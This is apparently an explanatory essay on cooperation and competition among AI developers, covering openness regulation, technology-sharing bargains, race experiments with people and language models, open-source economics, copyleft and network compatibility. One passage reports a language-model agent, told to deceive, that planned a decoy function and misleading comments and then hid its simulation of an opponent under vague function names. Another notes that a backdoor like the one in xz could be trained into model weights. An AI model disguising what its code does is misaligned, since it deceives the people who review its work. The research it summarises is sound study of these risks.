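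In one example, the model's starting quality is 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model almost entirely closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each firm's payoff is about 0.048. The regulator then sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. The developer opens the model to exactly 0.6, the specialist raises its quality to 0.27, and the payoffs rise to 0.058 for the developer and 0.109 for the specialist. The firms don't reach this outcome without regulation because the rule also changes their bargain, raising the developer's share of the revenue not given away through openness from 53 to 97 per cent.

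At that share, a closed model would earn the developer 0.092 before the penalty, so any penalty above about 0.034 would make it comply. Qiu and colleagues give a general formula for this break-even penalty, but it assumes the final quality is the same whether or not the developer opens its model. The formula puts the break-even penalty well above 0.05, which contradicts their own example.

If the starting model is ten times as good and nothing else changes, complying with a threshold of 0.6 would lose the developer money however the two firms split the revenue, because the release costs grow tenfold and the specialist has little left to add. No penalty can then make the developer open the model. At a 97 per cent share, it would pay any penalty up to 0.92 and keep the model closed, and above that it would withdraw the model from the market. Qiu and colleagues describe both results as possible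 harms of regulation, since a penalty that is too small for its threshold costs the firms money without opening the model, and one that is too large can remove the product. They suggest scaling penalties to the quality of the model.

A single threshold therefore tends to lead developers to open weak models and keep strong ones closed, much as B and C open without any rule while A does not. Unlike a universal mandate, it would leave most of a leader's advantage in place. It also gives developers a reason to meet the threshold and go no further, so the legal definition of "open" determines whether rivals receive only the weights or also the data and training code.

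Qiu and colleagues model only one developer, so they leave out rivals' reactions. They suggest competition between developers as a subject for later work. They also mention that a threshold could work through cooperation, because a firm that expects its competitors to meet the standard may feel pressure to meet it too, even if the penalty is small.

### Sharing in return for restraint

In all these models, a release is available to everyone. A leader could instead offer its technology only to rivals that hold back. Suppose access to the leader's technology is worth 3 a year to a laggard, and running its own race is worth 2. If access depends on restraint, the laggard gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, but if the technology is public, it gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. Conditional access therefore gives the laggard a reason to hold back, whereas public release helps it even if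 it races.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models when such a bargain would hold between two states. In each period, a state that does research has some chance of making a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which from then on benefits the state that made it and harms the other. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends and they race.

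The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, since only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

Whether they agree depends on the size of the gap. In one example, the winner gains 1 per period from the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is two. An open release that narrowed the gap from two to one would therefore give away what the leader had to offer and make the laggard unwilling to cooperate.

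Lower stakes do not necessarily make the bargain more likely. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader never shares because it has less to fear from a race. When basic advances are worth little in themselves, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without an offer.

Paying the laggard to stay out is sometimes easier than sharing technology, but it can fail where sharing works. As the leader pulls ahead, the laggard's threat to re-enter the race weakens, and eventually the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races before it happens, so the leader has no reason to pay in the first place. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten re-entry, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the agreement.

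Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side cannot see the other's actions. If the laggard can do research in secret, the bargain sometimes survives, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off or when accidents, which would expose the cheating, are likely or very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. That arrangement can collapse by bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating. Both results come from computations for particular parameter values, with two states and no other rivals.

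Their historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. Objections came from several countries that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and from 1967 the superpowers added the promise of civilian help. Around 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

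The case fits the theory, but the help may have had drawbacks. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty lowers the chance of starting a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers helped only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. Security guarantees from the superpowers also gave many countries a reason not to seek a bomb.

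A developer cannot use open weights for this kind of bargain, because a rival that breaks its promise keeps every model it has downloaded. The developer can stop publishing new models, but that punishes every rival for one rival's breach. A copyleft licence does attach a condition to sharing, but it requires others to share their changes, not to slow down.

Access through an API is much easier to withdraw from a single rival, and Stafford and Trager mention it as another way for a leader to compensate a laggard. But a rival that only uses the technology learns little about how to build it, so the gap would widen. The leader could eventually cut off access without fearing a race, just as it could stop paying cash.

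## Experiments with people and language models

In theory, letting rivals see each other can make them cut corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, or allow them to slow down together, as in the pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh. Experiments can test how players respond, though on a very small scale.

### An AI race with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further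 ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

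The first four columns of figures show the average points for players who make the same choice throughout. The last column shows how often real players chose unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

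For players who never vary their choice, the two riskier versions are Stag Hunts, because each player does best by making the same choice as the other. In the 10 per cent version, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is little reason to cooperate.

Players facing a 90 per cent risk still chose unsafe more than half the time, perhaps because a single unsafe choice can win the race at a much lower risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice wins by half a step and carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback. That strategy is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

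The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose the unsafe option. The data supported neither prediction. The main findings come from analyses that the researchers decided on afterwards and describe as exploratory.

### What players did when they could see their rival

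Between rounds, players saw their rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and progress. The clearest pattern was that they copied each other. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe as after the rival had chosen safe.

Some of this effect may arise because some pairs are more inclined to race than others, not because players react to their rivals. Another of the paper's regressions allows for such differences between pairs. In that regression, for players whose own last choice was safe, an unsafe rival multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3 instead of 1.9, and the effect is just short of statistical significance. But reciprocity could itself make some pairs more aggressive, so the lower figure may be an underestimate.

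The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players chose safe in the previous round, a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option has about a 43 per cent chance of choosing unsafe when one step ahead, and 57 per cent when one step behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and only if the analysis controls for first-round choices. Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. A regression that assumes position has the same effect in every situation shows no clear effect of falling behind. Players get ahead by choosing unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

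Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to imitate those with higher earnings. The players use four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last choice after opening with either safe or unsafe. If imitation depends strongly on earnings, always unsafe dominates at 10 per cent risk, the copier that opens with unsafe at 60 per cent, and the copier that opens with safe at 90 per cent, where unsafe choices almost disappear. Real players, however, chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time at 90 per cent risk. The simulation fits the data best when imitation depends only weakly on earnings and players often switch strategy at random. It then reproduces the differences between the groups, but largely through noise. None of the strategies responds to race position, so the simulation can't be used to test whether falling behind makes players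 reckless.

Every player could see the rival's position, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a disclosure rule revealed it. The results suggest that players respond more to what a rival has just done than to who is ahead, so disclosing conduct could spread caution or recklessness, depending on what it reveals. The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that gives developers a reason to slow down together, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas in the race models a disaster harms everyone.

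### Copying whoever earns the most

In the 1990s the economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how information affects competition between firms, using laboratory markets in which players repeatedly decided how much to produce. More information about each rival's output and profit made the markets more competitive, while more information about demand and costs made them less so. Some players imitated successful rivals when they had the data to do so.

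Imitation has this effect because the largest producer earns the most when every firm has the same costs and sells at the same price. If the price is 5 and each unit costs 2 to make, a firm selling 10 units earns 30 and one selling 12 earns 36. The larger firm looks like the one to copy, although its extra output has lowered the price for everyone. If the others copy it, output rises again and they all earn less.

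This was good for customers, but the same habit could undermine restraint. If published rankings show that the fastest developer also has the most customers, its rivals may copy its speed without considering that this increases the danger for all of them.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly often use versions of tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They can only do this if they can see that move, just as Denmark's concrete suppliers could see what their rivals charged once invoice prices were public.

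A plausible explanation is that information about conduct lets a player respond to a particular rival's move, while information about relative success encourages everyone to copy the winner. The market experiments don't cleanly separate these effects because players learned their rivals' outputs and profits together. In the AI race, reciprocity didn't always lead to restraint, because players copied unsafe choices too.

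### Language models that know each other's record

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models instead of people. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues had six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by not cooperating. In a single round with nothing added to encourage cooperation, all the recent models defected.

The experiments then tested four ways to support cooperation. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record with others, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that paid them according to what each did. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Of the four, a public record of conduct is the closest to a disclosure rule. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses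 those results in a rough comparison that ranks a public record above repetition but below contracts and mediation.

The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest. Cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated populations in which the highest-earning models spread. This suggests that a record of past conduct helps companies cooperate, but that an enforceable agreement would help more. Enforceable agreements are also the most likely to raise antitrust problems.

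### Programs written by language models

Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs used in their simulations, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to write programs. The researchers first tested whether models could read such code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84 per cent after the researchers had replaced nearly every meaningful word in the code.

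Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then wrote programs for the same game and for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each can gain a point by taking a coin that makes the other lose two. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new program of its own.

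All three types did best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited these agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulations of which types would spread over time, populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

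The agents could read each other's code, and they did so most often in the first stage. Code reading then dropped sharply as they came to rely mostly on how earlier games had gone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs also became simpler, and many were variants of tit-for-tat.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game showed how openness can help an exploiter. Its opponent's published program followed a simple, predictable rule. The agent wrote a program that simulated the opponent's next move before choosing its own. It planned to disguise this with a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the simulation under vague function names. A developer that publishes exactly how it will respond to its rivals could be just as easy to exploit.

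In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar ones. They cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten matches, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. The pairs had not agreed on any code beforehand, so they were less fragile than programs that cooperate only with exact copies. However, the instructions suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of the result. The programs are also far simpler than a company's decisions, and they run exactly as written.

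### Strategies in plain language

Companies publish policies in words, which are easier to read than code but harder to apply exactly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine written strategies against each other. In each pairing, one player saw the other's strategy and then decided whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all, after which the roles reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the decision-maker's strategy.

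| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 |

The table shows the top two strategies and the two unconditional ones, which came last. When two Mirrors meet, each rule depends on the other, so they could consistently both share or both refuse. Claude chose sharing. In the program games, Löb's theorem settled this for FairBot, but here it depended on the model's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decisions as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78, so the results depend little on which of these models reads the documents.

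Conditional cooperation did well largely because of the set-up. Seven of the nine strategies shared with some players but not with Selfish, so Selfish was bound to do badly. The scoring also assumed that money matters less the more one has, so a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. And since the model applied each document as written, no player could publish one policy and follow another. Glass also describes a 2013 contest that had no model to interpret the strategies. Programmers entered programs that could read each other's code, and the top three ignored that code and played at random.

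### Trust based on irrelevant information

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Given only a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

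Suppose the other player makes the same choice with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of twice the score and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50 per cent. Many models reasoned roughly like this. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as independent of its own, which makes defection the better choice at any score.

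The models were much worse at judging whether the score meant anything. Of the five tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the score as noise when the researchers said it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Even so, when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated in about a quarter of cases and Gemma in about two-thirds. In an earlier test, three models cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable.

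Results also varied widely depending on which real test was used to score similarity. When the researchers measured how often models gave the same answers to difficult academic questions, pairs gained less than 2 per cent of what cooperation could have added to their payoffs. The figure was around 72 per cent when they used answers about moral choices or personality. However, models that agree on a personality test may still disagree about whether to defect.

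A company that lets language models negotiate for it could therefore trust a rival because of a reassuring number that has nothing to do with how the rival will behave. If a disclosure rule leads to published safety ratings, those ratings would need to measure relevant conduct, such as whether a developer delays a release when its tests go badly.

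## Evidence from open-source software

The players in those experiments had at most a few pounds at stake. Software companies have handed valuable work to their competitors for decades, so their record is evidence on whether rivals will contribute to a common good when real money depends on it. Their willingness to share is surprising because nobody can stop anyone else from viewing, copying, modifying or redistributing the code, a condition that *The Origins and Rationale for Open Source Projects and Communities* calls "radical transparency". A company can therefore take everything and give nothing back, which economists call free riding.

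### Why anyone gives code away

In 1994 Brian Behlendorf was running the server for *Wired* magazine's website on free software from a computing centre at the University of Illinois, whose staff were slow to respond when users suggested fixes. He and six others set up a mailing list to pool fixes, and in 1995 released their own version, Apache. By September 1999 it ran on 55 per cent of publicly visible web servers. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) studies this case alongside the programming language Perl and the email program Sendmail.

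In all three cases the founders were solving a problem they had at work. Someone who has already fixed a bug for their own use loses little by giving the fix away. Lerner and Tirole add a delayed reward, which they call signalling. A programmer who does good work in public gains the respect of other programmers and may get job offers or investment. The incentive is stronger when more of the right people can see the work and when the work is better evidence of talent. Open code meets both conditions, because an employer can see who wrote each part and how hard it was. Hann and colleagues followed three Apache projects from 1998 to 2002 and found that promotion within the Apache community was associated with wages 13 to 27 per cent higher, depending on rank. Part of that difference may exist because employers value the same talent that won the promotion.

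Signalling also creates a coordination problem. Programmers who want an audience join projects that they expect others to join, so a project can fail simply because everyone expects it to. This is a Stag Hunt, and the activity programmers see in a project can lead them to join or leave. For example, many developers left XEmacs, a text-editing project, when its popularity first dipped.

A company needs another reason to pay its staff for such work. Usually it sells something that becomes more valuable when the shared code improves. Red Hat sold support for the Linux operating system, and Intel could expect to sell more processors if computers came with a free operating system. Lerner and Tirole conclude that a company should open its own program only if the extra profit on the related product exceeds the profit it gives up. Opening is most attractive to a company that is too small to compete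 with the program or is falling behind the leader. This agrees with the models in which laggards open first and leaders stay closed.

Opening a program's code doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it. Netscape published part of its browser's code as Mozilla in 1998, and by 2000 outsiders had posted only about two dozen contributions. Lerner and Tirole guess that the most interesting work was already done, and that programmers doubted Netscape would keep the code public. Their account predates Firefox, which grew out of the same code and became a serious competitor to Microsoft's browser after 2004. They also chose three successful projects, so their cases are better evidence of why people contribute than of how often they do.

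### What contributors gain over free riders

Companies benefit from open-source software whether or not they contribute to it. In *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (2016), Nagle found that firms that used more free open-source software were more productive, and that cost savings did not explain all of the gain. In *Learning by Contributing* (2018), he found that firms that paid employees to contribute got up to 100 per cent more productive value from using the software than firms that only used it. He attributes this to learning, since employees who submit code get feedback from more experienced users on how to use the software better.

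The size of the effect is uncertain. A 2016 conference version, *Learning By Contributing*, put it at 11 per cent. Nagle matched contributors with similar firms and followed firms over time, which removes many differences between contributors and other firms. But a firm that hires a better technical director might start contributing and start using software well in the same year, and the comparison could then credit the director's effect to contributing.

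If Nagle is right, a contributor gains something that free riders can't copy, and contributing may benefit a firm whatever its rivals do. A firm in that position isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so its willingness to share code is poor evidence that it would cooperate on safety, where a developer that holds back on its own puts itself at a disadvantage and its rivals get part of the benefit.

*Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* models companies that buy parts made to a shared hardware design. Each extra user increases the quantity manufactured, which lowers the price for all of them, while makers of closed designs lose volume. Competing companies can therefore profit from opening a design even if most users are free riders who never improve it.

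### Splitting the work

Baldwin and Clark (2006) argue in *The Architecture of Participation* that free riding depends on how the code is built. Their central idea is modularity, the ability to work on one part of a program without disturbing the rest.

Suppose a program is worth 10 to each of two companies and costs 6 to write. If B writes it, A gets 10 by waiting and only 4 by writing its own version, so each hopes that the other will do the work. Now suppose the program splits into two halves, each worth 5 and costing 3, and each company has the staff to write one. If B writes one half, A gets 5 by waiting and 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 by writing the other. A now does better by contributing than by free riding, because it gains the half that B did not write.

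Their other property, option value, exists because developers don't know in advance how good a piece of work will be. If an attempt at a module is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, then on average one attempt is worth 5 and the better of two is worth 6.5. A second developer's attempt at the same module therefore adds value, as long as everyone can use the better result.

Developers still face a Prisoner's Dilemma once they finish a module, because they can already use it themselves and publishing it takes time. Baldwin and Clark suggest making publication easier, rewarding it, and relying on developers' repeated dealings with each other. Apache did much of this. Its interface let programmers add features without changing the core, its website credited everyone who helped, even those who only reported a problem, and a significant change needed three votes in favour and no vetoes from a committee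 of proven contributors.

The argument assumes that a program's value is the sum of its modules' values, which is often untrue of real programs. The example above also leaves out competition. If the two companies sell rival products, A loses some sales when B uses A's half. Rivals therefore find it easiest to share code that doesn't affect which product customers choose, such as the software that runs their servers.

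### A few people do most of the work

In 2024, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated the value of open-source software from the cost of replacing it. Writing the widely used programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The larger figure depends heavily on assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Because the software's value so far exceeds the cost of writing it, the code can survive a great deal of free riding.

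The work is unevenly spread, however. About 5 per cent of the developers, some 3,000 people, created 96 per cent of the value, according to The Decoder's *Study*. In heise online's *Harvard study*, the researchers warn that companies contribute too little. Lerner and Tirole also found uneven contributions in 1999 data from a Linux site, where 9 per cent of the developers supplied over 38 per cent of the contributions.

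They also predicted that work on documentation, technical support and compatibility with older versions would go undone. Such work wins little admiration from other programmers, so signalling gives people little reason to do it. Much security maintenance has the same problem, since nobody notices the attacks it prevents.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys, and the code containing it had been public for two years. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations. Some of the world's richest companies depended on it, and each could reasonably expect the others to look after it.

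Within weeks, about a dozen of them, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each promised $100,000 a year for three years to a joint fund run by the Linux Foundation. Lerner and Tirole had written in 2000 that free-riding would keep company subsidies small unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. The companies formed one only after an accident embarrassed all of them at once.

In December 2021 a flaw known as Log4Shell let attackers take over computers by sending a line of text to Log4j, a free program that records events for a huge number of business systems. A handful of volunteers maintained Log4j. Anyone could look for flaws in its open code, but nobody in particular was responsible for doing so. In May 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three other companies pledged $30 million towards a security plan that its organisers expected to cost about $150 million over two years.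 The companies pledged the money only after the damage, and it was a tiny fraction of what the code was worth to them.

### Copyleft as a duty to disclose

All of the contributions described so far were voluntary. Copyleft licences are the closest thing software has to a disclosure rule, and they arose after one party stopped cooperating. Programmers had shared the Unix operating system informally until the early 1980s, when its owner, AT&T, began to enforce its property rights. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, responded by founding the Free Software Foundation, which published the General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change a program under this licence, but if they distribute a version of it, they must offer its source code on the same terms. This also applies to separately written code that someone has mixed into the program.

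The GPL requires companies to share source code only when they distribute the program. A company that sells a device containing a modified GPL program must offer the source code to whoever receives it, and those people may pass it on. A company that runs its modified version only on its own computers doesn't have to share the source code, even if millions of customers use the program over the internet. A stricter licence, the Affero GPL, gives the same rights to people who use the program through a network.

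An example shows how the licence affects incentives. Two rival firms, A and B, each make one improvement to a shared program. A firm gains 2 from every improvement it uses and loses 1 for every improvement its rival uses. If both publish, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If both keep their improvements secret, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. If A keeps its improvement secret and B publishes, A gets 4 − 1 = 3 and B gets 2 − 2 = 0. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma between racing and holding back.

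Under copyleft, a firm that wants to sell a secret improvement has to build its product on other code, so it also loses the use of its rival's improvement. If B publishes, A gets 2 by publishing and at most 1, minus the cost of replacing the shared program, by leaving. If B has left, A gets 1 by staying and less than 1 by leaving. Publishing is now better in both cases. The licence works as a conditional offer much like FairBot's, but a court enforces it, and the firms do not need to read each other's intentions. The result no longer holds if a firm can use the code without distributing it, because it can then get 3 from secrecy again.

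The duty has led to disclosures that a company would not have chosen to make. In 2003 users discovered Linux inside a home router made by Linksys, which Cisco had just bought. After complaints, the company published the source code, and volunteers turned it into OpenWrt, which now runs on routers from many competing manufacturers.

Henkel (2006), in *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes*, surveyed 268 developers of embedded Linux, which runs inside devices such as machine controls and video recorders, to measure how far the licence's duty to share code reaches. On average, the firms revealed about half of the code they had written for it. They had several legal ways to protect the rest. They could wait until the product shipped, because the licence requires nothing before then, or give the code only to customers, who often had no reason to publish it. They could also put sensitive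 parts into separate modules, which the licence does not cover on a common reading.

Delay matters most for cooperation among AI developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing at intermediate levels of danger only if each learns of the other's progress soon enough. A duty that begins when a product ships requires no disclosure during the months or years of work before that. Still, half the code is a substantial amount, and firms released some of it earlier or more widely than the licence required because they wanted outsiders' help with it.

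Copyleft may also put contributors off. Fershtman and Gandal (2007), in *Open Source Software: Motivation and Restrictive Licensing*, found that output per contributor was much higher in projects with less restrictive licences. They suggest that people drawn to restrictively licensed projects mostly want recognition, and so do just enough to be listed as contributors. Other explanations are possible, since a project that attracts many casual helpers has lower output per head even if its total output is higher, and founders choose their licences for reasons that also affect who contributes. This correlation doesn't show that copyleft reduces the amount of shared code.

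Firms can also avoid a licence's disclosure duty by choosing other software. When the Free Software Foundation issued a stricter version of the GPL in 2007, Apple stopped taking new versions of several GPL programs and worked instead on a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) under a permissive licence, which lets anyone build closed products on the code. Apple kept contributing to that compiler, as did Google and other competitors, though none of them had to. A legal disclosure rule would be harder to avoid than a licence, because a developer would have to move abroad to come under a different law.

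### When a government changes the incentives

Almost all of this evidence comes from firms that chose their own projects and licences. A French policy change comes closer to an experiment. In September 2012 the government told public agencies to favour open-source software when buying technology, mainly to save money. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared subsequent changes in France with trends in other countries. French contributions to open-source software rose by nearly 600,000 a year, work that would have cost roughly $20 million a year to buy. He also estimates that the number of new technology companies rose by 9 to 18 per cent a year, while software patents fell by 5 to 16 per cent.

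The rule made open-source skills more valuable, and programmers and companies responded, though nobody was forced to publish code. France also began a national campaign for technology start-ups in 2013, which may have caused some of the later growth but is less likely to explain the drop in patents. Governments that want AI developers to contribute more could try the same approach through their own purchasing, which leaves each developer free to decide what it can safely release.

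### Rivals who resell the code

Companies that sell the shared program itself have a harder time than those that sell something alongside it. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis each built a business around a database or search program that anyone could use. Large cloud companies, above all Amazon, then offered such programs as paid services, which the licences allowed. Amazon earned money from renting out computers, while the small company that did most of the development had to compete with a paid service built on its own program.

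MongoDB changed its licence in 2018, Elastic in 2021 and Redis in 2024. MongoDB's new licence required anyone selling the program as a service to publish the code for the entire service, which no cloud company was likely to accept. Elastic and Redis offered the same licence as one option. The Open Source Initiative does not regard this licence as open source.

The license changes could not apply to versions already published. Amazon took the last open version of Elastic's program and continued it under the name OpenSearch, which programmers call forking. After Redis changed its license, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a similar fork, called Valkey, within about a week. Elastic added the Affero GPL as an option in 2024 and Redis did the same in 2025, so users can again get both programs on open-source terms.

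Each side therefore had some leverage over the other, because the developer could stop publishing and its rivals could keep developing the code without it. The threat of a fork limits how far a company can go in closing code that others depend on. It worked here because the rivals already had the code and the engineers to maintain it.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Some of the AI industry's work is ordinary open-source software and follows the same pattern. Meta created PyTorch, a set of tools for building and training models, and in 2022 handed it to a foundation whose board included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip-makers AMD and Nvidia. These companies compete hard, but better tools help them all sell computing power, chips or products.

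Model weights differ from open-source software in how much must be spent before there is anything to share. Seven people could start Apache with a mailing list, and the first version of Linux had only tens of thousands of lines of code. An advanced model first requires one very large training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That run resembles the program that costs 6 and can't be split, for which each company does best if another pays.

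Outsiders also find it hard to improve a model in small pieces. A programmer can change one line of code and see what it affects, but no single weight has a readable purpose, and training a model to do better at one task can make it worse at another. Users can partly get around this by adding small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task, and researchers sometimes combine adapted versions by averaging their weights. But reviewers can only test these contributions, whereas Apache's committee could read the code it was voting on.

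The difference between source code and model weights affects trust as well as convenience. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and he traced the delay to a back door in xz, a compression program used across Linux systems. An attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of its lone maintainer. Freund found the back door because he could take the program apart. He would have had much less evidence to work with if someone had trained the same kind of back door into a model's weights.

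Users of open models publish many adapted versions, but the original developer can rarely merge them into its next model, which it usually trains from scratch. The developer mostly gets back techniques, bug reports and better tools for running the model. In the race example based on Mladenovic and colleagues, developers B and C opened their models because each gained 1.5 from outsiders' work. If they got so little back that this gain fell to 0.4, neither would open its model, because C's release would give its best rival 0.5 and B's would give its best rival 1.

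Copyleft on model weights would have trouble correcting this. Much commercial use of AI happens on the provider's own computers, so a duty triggered by distribution would not cover it, and only terms like those of the Affero GPL would. Copyleft licences also rely on copyright, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. Finally, a rival can train its own model on an open model's answers without copying its weights.

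Forking is also a weaker option for users of open-weight models than for users of open-source software. When Redis changed its terms, its rivals could keep improving the last open version with the engineers they had. If an AI developer stops releasing weights, its users keep the last model, but someone has to pay for the next training run, and the model falls behind in the meantime. Users who build on open weights therefore have much less power to hold the developer to its policy.

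## Evidence from shared interfaces

A developer gives up much less by sharing an interface than by releasing weights, because rivals don't get the model. Since 2023, AI companies that otherwise compete have adopted several of the same interfaces. Economists had worked out decades earlier when rivals would want to share an interface and when they would refuse.

### Why a leader resists compatibility

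Some products, such as telephones, are worth more to each user when more people use them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, point out that the same is true of computers, because a popular machine attracts more software. If two firms make their products compatible, the users of both form a single network.

Suppose a product is worth 0.1 to a buyer for each user on its network, and two firms have 80 and 20 users. The products are worth 8 and 2 if they are incompatible, and 10 each if they are compatible. The larger firm could charge 6 more than its rival if the products were incompatible, but no more than its rival if they were compatible. It therefore has a reason to resist compatibility, even though compatibility would make its own product more valuable.

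Profit also depends on how many customers each firm attracts, and Katz and Shapiro's equations account for this. Suppose the most eager customer would pay 10 for the product even if nobody else used it, the next 9.9, and so on down, past zero, to people who want it only for its network. Suppose also that production costs nothing and users beyond the hundredth add no value. The equations then give these results.

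| | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, 80 and 20 users | 640 | 40 | 500 |
| Incompatible, 50 users each | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Compatible, 67 users each | 444 | 444 | 889 |

When the two firms' products are incompatible, an equal split and a split of 80 and 20 are both equilibria of the same market. If customers expect a firm to be large, they will pay more for its product, and that makes it large. Firms of equal size both gain from compatibility. With a split of 80 and 20, compatibility leaves the larger firm worse off by 196 and the smaller one better off by 404, so they could still agree to it if the smaller firm paid the larger one between 196 and 404.

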